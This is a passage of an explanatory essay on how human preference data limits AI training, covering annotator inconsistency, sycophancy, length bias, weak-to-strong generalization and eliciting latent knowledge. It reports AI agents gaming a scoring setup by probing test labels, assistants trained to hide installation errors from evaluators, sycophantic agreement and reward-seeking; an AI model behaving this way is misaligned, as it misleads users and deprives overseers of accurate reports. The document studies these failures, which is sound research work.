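The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. Three pairs of prompts made what the researchers considered the same request in different words. A person's two ratings were within 15 points 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. People seem to be least consistent about the requests on which developers most need guidance. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a similar request that mentioned suppressing the automatic shutdown. The average ratings of those two prompts differed by 15 points. For a pair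 about Goldman Sachs that most people considered nearly harmless, only 5% of people changed their rating by more than 30 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues also measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, compared with random selections of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. They report that removing the inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

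The 18.6% figure is hard to interpret. The paper's appendix describes a simulation with panels of five, in which the verdict changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half of annotators took part, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. The appendix doesn't give a total beside these counts. If 18.6% refers to the 17 prompts alone, there were about 91 prompts in total. If it combines both counts, there were about 150, and removing the less consistent annotators changed the verdict on only about 11% of them.

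I also doubt that the measure captures inconsistency. Some privacy questions are much more harmful than others, so a person who distinguishes carefully between them will give more varied ratings than one who rates them all 90. The simulation shows that judgments of harm depend on who makes them, but the people it removed may have had real preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering people this way produces better reward models.

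Variable choices can still be useful. Someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley-Terry model can represent. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences, but not for non-attitudes or for answers that depend on irrelevant features such as wording.

Random answers do limited damage, however. If half of all answers are coin tosses and the other half favour A by 75 to 25, then 62.5% favour A overall. The gap in scores shrinks from 1.10 to 0.51, but A is still ahead, and this can be detected with enough data. An irrelevant influence that pushes many annotators in the same direction is more dangerous, because more data then only makes the wrong answer look more certain. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions might have this effect. This is still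 a hypothesis, but they have a plan for testing it.

### Agreeing with the user

The best-known bias in RLHF is sycophancy, where a chatbot agrees with users even when they are wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically how training can turn a slight bias among annotators into a large one in the chatbot. Suppose a user states a false belief, the original model agrees 20% of the time, and 60% of annotators prefer agreement to correction. The reward model then scores the agreeing reply higher by ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. The parameter τ sets how strongly training keeps the chatbot close to the original model. With τ = 0.2, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6, from 0.25 to 1.9, so the chatbot agrees about 65% of the time.

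To find out how often reward models favour agreement, researchers added a user's mistaken suggestion or challenge to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger sets of candidates, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others, so RLHF can also make a chatbot more willing to correct people.

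A reward model may favour agreement even when it can identify the right answer. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions where each had given the correct answer the highest score. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured agreement with the user between 24% and 63% of the time. The researchers tried to remove this tendency by deleting a direction in the model's internal activity, but they could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other problems.

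Whether the annotators are to blame is less clear. Shapira and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which replies that matched the user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred, even after controlling for truthfulness. But *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), which examined three sets of human comparisons, found a preference for agreement only for certain combinations of claims, users and instructions to annotators.

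Both findings could be right. If users are usually correct, then replies that agree with them are usually correct too, and a reward model may learn to reward agreement even when annotators cared only about accuracy. Annotators may also share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this happens more when the person who writes the prompt also judges the replies, which would be worth testing because developers can easily give the two jobs to different people.

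Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the example above, subtracting 0.41 from the agreeing reply's score would keep the agreement rate at 20%. But the penalty applies only when the user's belief is false, and developers can't learn that from the preferences, so they need another way to know. Shapira and colleagues have not tested this minimal version in training.

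### Longer answers

Annotators' preference for longer replies can be modest. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that the replies people chose were on average only slightly longer than those they rejected, and that length was only weakly related to which reply won. Longer replies also often contain more useful information, so a difference in length doesn't prove a bias toward length.

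A preference for length is more worrying when it leads people to choose answers that are worse in an important way. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that winning replies to clinical questions were systematically longer, and that preference was negatively associated with safety scores. AI judges, which developers increasingly use in place of people, also rank longer answers higher. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), doubling the length of a medical answer was associated with an improvement of 1.31 places in the judges' rankings, even among answers to the same question.

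Developers have known about length bias for years, and some have overcorrected. Fein and colleagues gave reward models a wrong answer and a correct answer to a school maths problem. The correct answer was either concise (about 171 words) or padded (about 477). An older reward model did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but usually chose it when it was padded. Several newer models, trained on data meant to remove the preference for length, were more likely to reject the correct answer when it was padded.

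Correcting one bias can also create another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty for long replies. The replies became shorter as intended, but they expressed more confidence and gave fewer correct answers to open trivia questions. Multiple-choice scores stayed the same. Without the penalty, the same training left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty was responsible. A likely reason is that the reward model also gives higher scores to confident replies, so a model that can no longer gain points by writing more can still gain them by sounding sure. In Fein and colleagues' tests, all five reward models scored a blunt wrong answer higher than the same wrong answer with an admission of uncertainty.

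Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published attempts to correct such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out this kind of substitution. They recommend checking the trained model's replies for changes in length, confidence and sycophancy together, because testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of old replies isn't enough.

### Three remedies

One remedy is to learn separate scores for each group of annotators. In the 60–40 example, a chatbot that knew which group a user belonged to could give A to the 60 and B to the 40. If everyone must get the same reply, the developers must choose a rule for combining the scores. MaxMin-RLHF, for example, aims to maximize the worst-off group's score. In Borda points per person, A gives the two groups 2 and 0, B gives them 1 and 2, and C gives them 0 and 1. B therefore wins under this rule, as it did under Borda count,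 but this time because the developers decided to protect the minority.

This requires a common scale for the groups, which comparisons don't provide. Adding 10 to all of one group's scores would fit its choices equally well. Group scores can also hide differences between individuals, as the simulated juries of annotators showed for offensive comments. And they don't prevent flattery, since a group that shares a false belief may reward a chatbot for repeating it.

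Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional rewards, which give each reply a range of possible scores instead of a single number. One version learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each reply, and predicts choices with:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the result into a probability. Developers can take a wide range as a sign that people disagree about a reply or are judging it by different standards.

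They tested the idea with jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, after training on a dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data preferred the harmful reply for 25.1% of the jailbreaks. Another version of the distributional model did so for 32.1% when it used average scores, but only 13.4% when it judged each reply by the bottom 1% of its range. It picked the more helpful reply to harmless prompts 66.2% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

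The improvement comes from both caution and representing disagreement. The same caution would penalize a useful reply that a few people strongly dislike. It wouldn't help with a bias that everybody shares, because a flattering reply that all annotators enjoy gets a high score with a narrow range.

Developers can address shared biases directly with written principles. They can instruct annotators, or a model that judges replies in the annotators' place, to prefer a reply that corrects a false belief over one that endorses it. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for this approach. This approach changes the standard from what people like to what the principle requires, and outsiders can read the principle and object to it.

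Someone still has to write the principles and apply them to particular replies, and "helpful" is as ambiguous in a written principle as in any other instruction. A written standard also doesn't guarantee that a judge will ignore irrelevant features. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, AI judges scored medical answers against a rubric, and doubling an answer's length was associated with a score 0.59 points higher.

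For questions of taste, I would use group scores or distributions, because a single score hides real disagreement. For questions of fact, I would use a principle that puts accuracy first and check answers against sources other than the annotators' approval, because neither group scores nor distributions can establish who the president of South Africa is. Many prompts involve both, such as a request for an encouraging reply to a business plan that rests on a mistaken sales figure. People's preferences can determine how gently the chatbot points out the mistake, but not whether the figure is correct.

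## Can a system trained on human answers become better than the humans?

A model trained on people's answers can become more accurate than any of those people, though it can also pick up their mistakes, as reward models do when they learn to favour flattery. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) describes five ways a model can outperform the people it learns from, the simplest of which is averaging out their random errors.

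Suppose eleven annotators answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when at least six of them are:

P(majority right) = Σ C(11, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 6 to 11, ≈ 0.92

A model that learns to give the majority answer will therefore be right 92% of the time. It still won't give a correct answer that all the annotators missed. The chance that all eleven are wrong about a question is 0.3¹¹, or about two in a million, so at least one of them nearly always had the right answer.

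If all eleven annotators are wrong about the same 30% of questions, the majority is also right only 70% of the time. Partly shared errors also limit the gain from majority voting. Suppose a misconception misleads every annotator on 20% of the questions, and each is independently right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Each annotator is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority is right only 80% of the time, and adding more annotators wouldn't raise it above 80%.

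### Four other ways to beat the source

People mostly write about what they know, so a model that predicts the typical answer will sound like an entomologist when asked about insects and a hydrologist when asked about water. No single person has all these specialities. Predicting the typical answer works less well when the people who write most about a subject know least about it. Cunningham notes that GPT-4, asked in 2023 about people born under Virgo, listed their character traits as if they were facts.

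A model can also combine what different people know. Suppose one person knows that b = 3 and a + c = 7, and another knows that c = 2 and a + b = 8. Neither can work out a, but anyone who knows all four facts can work out that a = 5. Similarly, a language model might translate between two languages even if no living person speaks both.

The third possibility is that a model starts with better assumptions than humans about which patterns are likely. A model trained on astronomical records might pick up a cycle that no astronomer had noticed. It might still repeat the astronomers' mistaken prediction when asked where Venus will be on 16 June, but give the correct position when asked to continue a log of observations. Cunningham knew of no clear example of this in a language model.

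Finally, people can often recognise good work they couldn't produce themselves, and training on human ratings uses this ability. In one experiment Cunningham cites, people preferred a model's summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. The comparison may have been unfair to the human writers, because it isn't clear that they were aiming for the qualities the raters were told to reward.

These mechanisms matter most when the human answer is evidence of some independent fact. If a sentence means whatever most readers take it to mean, a model can interpret sentences more consistently than any one reader, but it can't discover that all the readers are wrong.

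### Learning a common mistake

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested whether language models repeat popular misconceptions. Its 817 questions cover subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories, and some people get them wrong because of a false belief. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 gave the true but useless answer that you smash a mirror, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

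The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of the questions truthfully. A person with internet access answered 94% of a sample of 250 truthfully. "No comment" counted as truthful, but only 21% of the model's answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones. They did better on ordinary questions with the same wording, so the misconceptions caused the problem. A model that predicts web text more accurately also predicts the superstitions in it more accurately. The 58% probably understates GPT-3's truthfulness on such subjects, though, because Lin and colleagues discarded some draft questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly.

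Those results are now out of date. Developers have since added a great deal of training beyond imitation, and current chatbots will explain that the bad luck is a superstition. A high score on the same questions would prove little today, because the questions and answers have been public for five years and a model may have learned them directly.

The 2026 audit of medical questions suggested that models may still share less familiar mistakes, although it can't show whether they learned those mistakes from people.

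### Chess players who outplay their teachers

Games are a good test of whether a model has surpassed the people it learned from, because the rules determine who wins. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on the written moves of chess games from the website Lichess. The models never saw a board or the rules. One learned only from players rated up to 1000, and others from players rated up to 1300 or 1500.

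The first two models reached ratings of around 1500. The model trained on the weakest players reached about 1450, and a player with that rating would expect to score about 93% of the points against an opponent rated 1000.

The result depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most probable answer. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move as often as it predicts the players in its data would. Lower temperatures usually work by raising each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose 60% of players would find the right move and 40% would blunder. At a temperature of 1, the model blunders 40% of the time. At 0.25, the odds of the right move rise from 1.5 to 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1, so it blunders only about 16% of the time. Near zero, it almost always plays the most popular move, which is equivalent to taking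 a majority vote.

Zhang and colleagues prove that in a simplified setting, a model that copies the players' probabilities exactly can't beat the best of them, because its expected result is the average of theirs. In their experiments, the model trained on the weakest players chose the best move, according to the chess program Stockfish, 22.6% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 29.6% of the time at 0.001. Most of the benefit came from large improvements in a few positions, as one would expect if the model was avoiding individual players' blunders.

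The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. The researchers suggest this is because better players make more similar moves, which leaves fewer random errors to remove, and they did find less variety in the moves of the stronger groups. But the other two models also levelled off near 1500, so that may be the limit for a model of this size playing from a list of moves. Zhang and colleagues also caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

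AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind described in 2017, learned by playing against itself, without human games. For comparison, its developers trained another network to predict human players' moves. That network predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but it played worse.

A test that used the human move as the correct answer would therefore have ranked the two networks the wrong way round. Self-play avoids this problem, but as Cunningham points out, it isn't imitation, because the program learns from who wins. It is also hard to use where no rule decides the result. (Mathematical proofs and some computer programs do allow checks of this kind.)

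### Weak models as teachers

Most human work has no equivalent of the final score in Go. If AI systems become better than people at such work, people may still have to train them with labels that are sometimes wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem at OpenAI by letting a small model play the part of the human. Their experiment has three steps:

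1. Train a small model on correct labels and measure its accuracy, called the weak performance.
2. Have the small model label new examples, train a large model on those labels, and measure the large model's accuracy. This is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling.

The large model has learned from a huge amount of text before step 2, so researchers hope the small model's labels will show it which task to do and that it will then do that task in its own way. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the large model, or student, becomes more accurate than the small model that supervised it.

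The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR), which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes as:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that it did as well as if all its labels had been correct. In one experiment, AlexNet, an old image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6%, supervised a much better vision model. The student reached 64.2%, and its ceiling was 74.9%:

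PGR = (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3 ≈ 0.42

A second student was less accurate, at 60.7%, but had a higher PGR of 0.58 because its ceiling was 63.7%.

The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task:

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Above 0.2, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | Encouraging the student to trust its own answers |
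| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size | Using models of intermediate size, each supervising the next |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people preferred | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the text of the conversations |

Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but the third result, which matters most for how developers train chatbots, was poor. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary RLHF will probably work badly for superhuman models unless researchers improve it.

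Their best method for the language questions mixes the supervisor's label with the student's own current answer, rounded to yes or no. For the largest students, the student's answer eventually gets 75% of the weight. If the supervisor is 80% confident of yes but the student leans towards no, the new training target is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.2, so the student learns to answer no. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The method strengthens the student's wrong answers as well as its right ones, so it works only if the student is usually right when the two disagree.

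### How much the student already knew

A high PGR doesn't mean that the student learned much from its supervisor. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, report how well students did before any training on the weak labels. In one test, a small Qwen3 model with an accuracy of 52.6% on general-knowledge questions supervised a much larger one:

| Training of the larger model | Accuracy |
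|---|---|
| None | 79.4% |
| Randomly chosen weak labels | 86.0% |
| Weak labels selected for reliability | 87.1% |
| Correct labels | 87.0% |

The untrained student has already recovered (79.4 − 52.6) / (87.0 − 52.6) ≈ 0.78 of the gap under the PGR formula. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid counting this as recovery by measuring from the untrained student's accuracy. On that scale, training on the random weak labels recovered 87% of the improvement that correct labels would have brought, and training on the selected ones recovered slightly more than 100%.

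To select the labels, they trained a small network to judge from the supervisor's internal activity whether its answer was right. About 98% of the selected answers on these questions were correct. The network needed correct labels to train on, but these could come from a different set of questions. It worked less well when the task changed altogether, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles, so someone must still have reliable answers to similar questions.

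### When the student can beat its supervisor

The success of weak-to-strong generalization is surprising because training rewards the student for matching its supervisor's answers. With unlimited data and training, a capable enough student should copy the supervisor perfectly and have a PGR of 0. Theoretical work in 2025 and 2026 has identified several conditions that can prevent this.

A model's prior training affects whether it can outperform its supervisor. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took hundreds of copies of two language models, Pythia and OLMo, saved at different points in training, and trained each copy on labels from a smaller model. The earliest copies, including roughly the first 15 of 154 for Pythia, did not outperform the smaller model. Later copies did, though the improvement eventually levelled off.

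A mathematical model offers an explanation for how a student model can outperform the weaker supervisor that labels its training data. A student that starts from random settings can't find the right rule for a hard task, even with correct labels. Earlier training can bring it close enough to that rule for the supervisor's imperfect labels to move it closer, until the supervisor's systematic errors prevent further improvement. In simulations, students that trained for too long gradually fell back towards the supervisor's level.

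Another condition is that the student must be unable to reproduce some of the supervisor's errors, or at least be prevented from doing so. Suppose a student can learn only straight lines, and its supervisor's answers wobble around a line that is slightly too steep. The student will smooth out the wobbles but copy the slope. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact formula for students of this general type, with errors measured as average squares:

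improvement = supervisor's error that the student can't represent − part of the truth that the student can't represent

Suppose the supervisor's error is 5, and the student can't represent part of the truth, which adds 2 to its own error. If the student can represent only 1 unit of the supervisor's error, it filters out the other 4, and its total error is 1 + 2 = 3. If it can represent 4 units, its total error is 4 + 2 = 6, which is worse than the supervisor's. Two equally accurate supervisors can therefore produce students with very different accuracy.

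Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled examples generally can't reveal which case applies, however many there are. Comparing several supervisors exposes errors on which they differ, but not errors they all share. A small number of correct labels can show which case applies, provided someone is able to supply them.

More labels don't always make the student better, either. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a supervisor and a student that are the same kind of linear model with the same number of parameters. If the student sees at least as many examples as it has parameters, it can work out the supervisor's rule exactly, including its errors. With very few examples, it learns too little. In between, it may miss more of the supervisor's errors than of the useful information, and so become more accurate than the supervisor.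 The paper cites a large 2025 study of language models in which adding labels from a supervisor also eventually removed the student's advantage.

This result also shows that prior training isn't always necessary, because these students had none. Yao and colleagues call it fundamentally necessary, but that seems right only for hard tasks like those they analyse. All three theories depend on models much simpler than a chatbot, so they help explain why a student might improve but can't predict how much a particular student will.

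### Nine Claude agents on the problem

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), a study in which AI agents tried to find better ways of training a strong model with a weak one. The study used two small Qwen models, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, and a dataset of comparisons between chatbot replies. Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.23.

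Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days. Each started from a different suggestion, and they shared their findings and code. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

One of their methods, which had a PGR of 0.78, resembles Dawid and Skene's way of estimating annotators' error rates and the correct answers together. The newer method estimates how likely the weak model is to be wrong on each example, combines this with the strong model's initial prediction, and trains the student on the resulting probabilities. It then uses the student's answers to improve the estimates, and repeats.

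The comparison with people was uneven because the researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which gave them many chances to fit the test set. Some cheated by changing one answer and checking whether the score went up, which told them the correct label for that example. On a coding task, some ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries.

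Results on new tasks are therefore more informative. The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, and the coding result was still twice the human one. Their second-best method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made coding performance worse.

Wen and colleagues then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance. They think Sonnet's initial judgments about which reply was better were too weak to correct the labels. They had asked the model to choose A or B immediately, and suggest that letting it reason first might work better.

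Anthropic describes the method in this trial as the agents' most effective one, but according to the technical report, it had scored 0.78. The method that scored 0.97 therefore seems not to have been tried in production. The study is good evidence that agents can search quickly for better training methods when a reliable score is available, but not yet that the methods they find on small models will work on large ones.

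### Why a weak model is not a human supervisor

All these experiments use tasks for which researchers already have correct labels. Researchers need the labels to calculate the PGR, and the Claude agents could improve their methods only because a program repeatedly gave them their score. People supervising a system that knows more than they do would have no such score on the questions they can't answer.

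The strong models in these experiments were also trained on a great deal of text by people who can do the tasks well, so weak labels may only need to bring out what the models learned from it. A superhuman ability might be harder to bring out, because no human text would contain examples of it. The AlexNet experiment partly answers this worry, since the students' earlier training included no image labels and they still recovered around half of the gap, though the task was still one that people can do.

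The most serious difference between these experiments and human supervision may be in the errors. Burns and colleagues made sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different ways, and the students' results varied widely. Students could learn to ignore random errors but tended to copy errors they could easily predict. In the main experiments, large models were surprisingly bad at copying a small model's mistakes, which helped them surpass it. Large models have had far more practice at predicting what people will say, so they may copy human errors more readily.

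To see what happens when copying is easy, the researchers wrote the weak model's answer into every question. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the method that encourages students to trust their own answers, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.05. A future model might be able to predict a human supervisor's verdict almost as easily as if it were written in the question.

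## Why does the criterion fail when the system knows more than its judge?

A human standard can fail in two ways when a system knows more than the people who judge it. First, if the target is the answer people would give, the system's extra ability goes unused. Suppose a program could learn to recognise an early sign of cancer that radiologists overlook. Training it to match their labels would teach it to ignore the sign, so it would miss the same cancers they do. Patients would lose a possible benefit, but they would be no worse off than with a radiologist.

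A system trained to win people's approval can end up worse than a person. It can win approval by doing the work well or by doing it badly in a way the judges won't notice, and training rewards both equally. Chatbots that flatter their users are a mild case, because users can usually check a flattering answer if they make the effort. The danger is greater when the judges couldn't find the fault even if they looked.

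### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains this danger with a thought experiment about a diamond in a vault. An AI system operates the vault's defences, which are too complicated for people to follow. One part of the system, the predictor, uses the current camera footage to predict what the camera will show after a proposed sequence of actions. Another part searches through many sequences and picks one whose predicted footage people would rate highly.

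Some sequences of actions keep the diamond safe. Others let a thief take it but leave a picture of it in front of the camera. Both produce the same footage, so people rate them equally. Yet the predictor must represent the difference in some form, or it could not have predicted that the camera would show a diamond in an empty vault. Christiano and colleagues use the term "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK) for the problem of getting a system to report such information.

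The obvious solution is to train a reporter, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal activity to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People label simple cases in which they are sure what happened, and the developers hope that the reporter will also give correct answers in complicated ones. But training could produce either of two reporters:

- A direct translator finds what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
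- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions, and gives that answer.

| What happens | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes it in full view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it after clumsily covering the camera | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it and leaves a perfect fake image | Safe (wrong) | Gone | Safe |

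The two reporters give the same answer whenever the human label is correct, so the developers can't use correct labels to tell which one they have trained. The reporters differ only when a fake deceives the person, and those are the cases where the developers need a reporter.

More labels of the same kind don't help. If they are all correct, both reporters still get full marks. If perfect fakes deceive the labellers in one case in 1,000, then in 10,000 examples the direct translator contradicts ten labels and the human simulator none. In a million examples, the direct translator contradicts 1,000. More data therefore only strengthens the case for the human simulator. (Random slips don't favour it, because it can't predict them either.)

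Better cameras and more attentive labellers would catch some of the fakes. Christiano and colleagues recommend independent sensors as a precaution, but they don't want safety to depend on adding sensors faster than the system guarding the diamond can get round them.

### Remedies and their counterexamples

The three researchers judge ideas through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for a conceivable situation where the method would still produce a human simulator.

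One proposal is to take the labels from someone who knows more than the observer. A human operator secretly tampers with the vault and then labels the result. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer thinks to check only numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that simulates this observer will answer "safe", which contradicts the operator's label, so it is penalized.

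The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a better observer, one who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter gets the operator's cases right but would still miss an attack that relies on physics nobody understands. If the operator learns more physics, the reporter can simulate a still better observer, and the problem remains as long as the predictor knows something that the best-informed person doesn't.

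Another proposal is to penalise complicated reporters. A human simulator has to model how people reason about everything in the vault, while a direct translator only has to find the predictor's information about the diamond. The translator seems simpler, so a complexity penalty should favour it.

That may stop being true if the predictor represents the world very differently from people. If it tracks individual atoms, even counting the people in a room requires a long chain of definitions. As the predictor grows, the translator could become more complicated while human reasoning does not. Christiano and colleagues admit that the example is unrealistic and that the physical world has only finite complexity, but they think other mismatches could have the same effect.

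The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a later contest for new ideas, which drew 197 proposals. One prizewinner, Sam Marks, suggested penalising reporters whose answers change abruptly. For example, a thief might raise a false screen in front of the camera in one second, then in half a second, a quarter of a second and so on, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames. A direct translator would report the theft every time, whereas a human simulator would report it nine times and then suddenly report that the diamond is safe, although the events have hardly changed.

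To use this, developers must measure how much the events have changed, and the natural measure is the change in the predictor's internal activity. But a predictor might store facts in something like sentences, where adding "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning. The direct translator's answers would then also seem to jump, so the penalty could fall on the wrong reporter.

These counterexamples show only that each method could fail. Christiano and colleagues chose this strict test because they fear that a method that works on systems about as capable as humans could break down soon afterwards, leaving little time to find another. Developers who need something now would still benefit from a method that usually works. The counterexamples also do not show whether ordinary training produces anything like a human simulator.

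### Judges who see only part of what happened

A judge can be mistaken without any exotic physics, simply by not seeing everything. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this situation mathematically for RLHF. Their evaluators compare two attempts at a task, but see only a log of each. The analysis uses four quantities:

- s is everything that happens in an attempt.
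- G(s) is the attempt's true value to the evaluator.
- O(s) is what the evaluator sees.
- B(s′ | O(s)) is the probability that the evaluator then gives to s′ being what happened.

An attempt's apparent value is the average over everything the evaluator thinks might have happened:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

The evaluator's choices depend on apparent values, so ordinary RLHF with unlimited data favours the behaviour with the highest average G_obs, which may not have the highest average G. The evaluator can be wrong in either direction:

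- overestimation error: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))
- underestimation error: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

In one of their examples, an assistant installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips. It can add an instruction that keeps error messages out of the log. Suppose installing both is worth 11, stopping after the drivers is worth 1, a failure that appears in the log is worth −4, and a hidden failure −5. CUDA installs successfully half the time.

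When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the assistant hid a failure or never tried. A hidden failure therefore has an apparent value of 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2, which is better than the −4 for an honest failure. Averaging over successes and failures gives:

| Behaviour | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Try CUDA and log any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
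| Try CUDA and hide any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 |

With these values, RLHF will train the assistant to hide errors unless the evaluator is more than 5/6 (83%) sure that a silent log means a hidden failure, although hiding them makes the evaluator worse off. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation because the assistant's behaviour has a higher average overestimation error (1.5 instead of 0) and a higher apparent value than the truly best behaviour. Their definition doesn't require an intention to deceive.

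Making the evaluator more suspicious only partly solves the problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time and the evaluator is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. Stopping after the drivers is the best behaviour and is worth 1, but the evaluator values it at 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 1 = −4.4. Trying CUDA and logging any errors has an expected value of only 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.5, but the evaluator sees this value accurately and prefers it. The assistant therefore attempts installations that usually fail, to show that it isn't hiding anything. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, where a system reduces the evaluator's underestimation error but achieves less true value.

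They prove that if what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, RLHF can go wrong only in these two ways. More exactly, take a behaviour that is best by apparent value but not by true value, and compare it with one that is best by true value but not by apparent value. The first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof rests on an identity that holds on average:

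apparent value = true value + E⁺ − E⁻

If one behaviour looks better than another but is worth less, its overestimation minus its underestimation (E⁺ − E⁻) must be larger. So it must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

The model assumes the evaluator's beliefs stay fixed, so it may make the problem look more permanent than it is. People who discover a few hidden failures become more suspicious. Lang and colleagues show that apparent and true value would match on average for an ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the assistant behaves. But people can learn how it behaves only if some of the hidden failures become known.

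Developers could also try to correct for what the evaluators don't see. In four small simulations where the developers knew the evaluator's beliefs exactly, the correction led to the best behaviour three times, though the researchers thought one of those successes was luck. In the remaining case the assistant went on hiding errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so developers can't infer from the evaluator's choices how much worse suppression is. Real evaluators also don't have a belief about every detail of a computer's state. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only people's expectations about the features they care about, an approach that *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops.

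Lang and colleagues also cite experiments in which preference training made wrong answers more convincing to human evaluators.

### Siding with the grader

A model that does what its developers want and one that does whatever earns a high score behave identically as long as the scores reward what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its work during training. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proceed in three steps:

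1. They train one copy of a model on about 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. Half say that the grader rewards one thing, and half say that another party, such as users, prefers the opposite.
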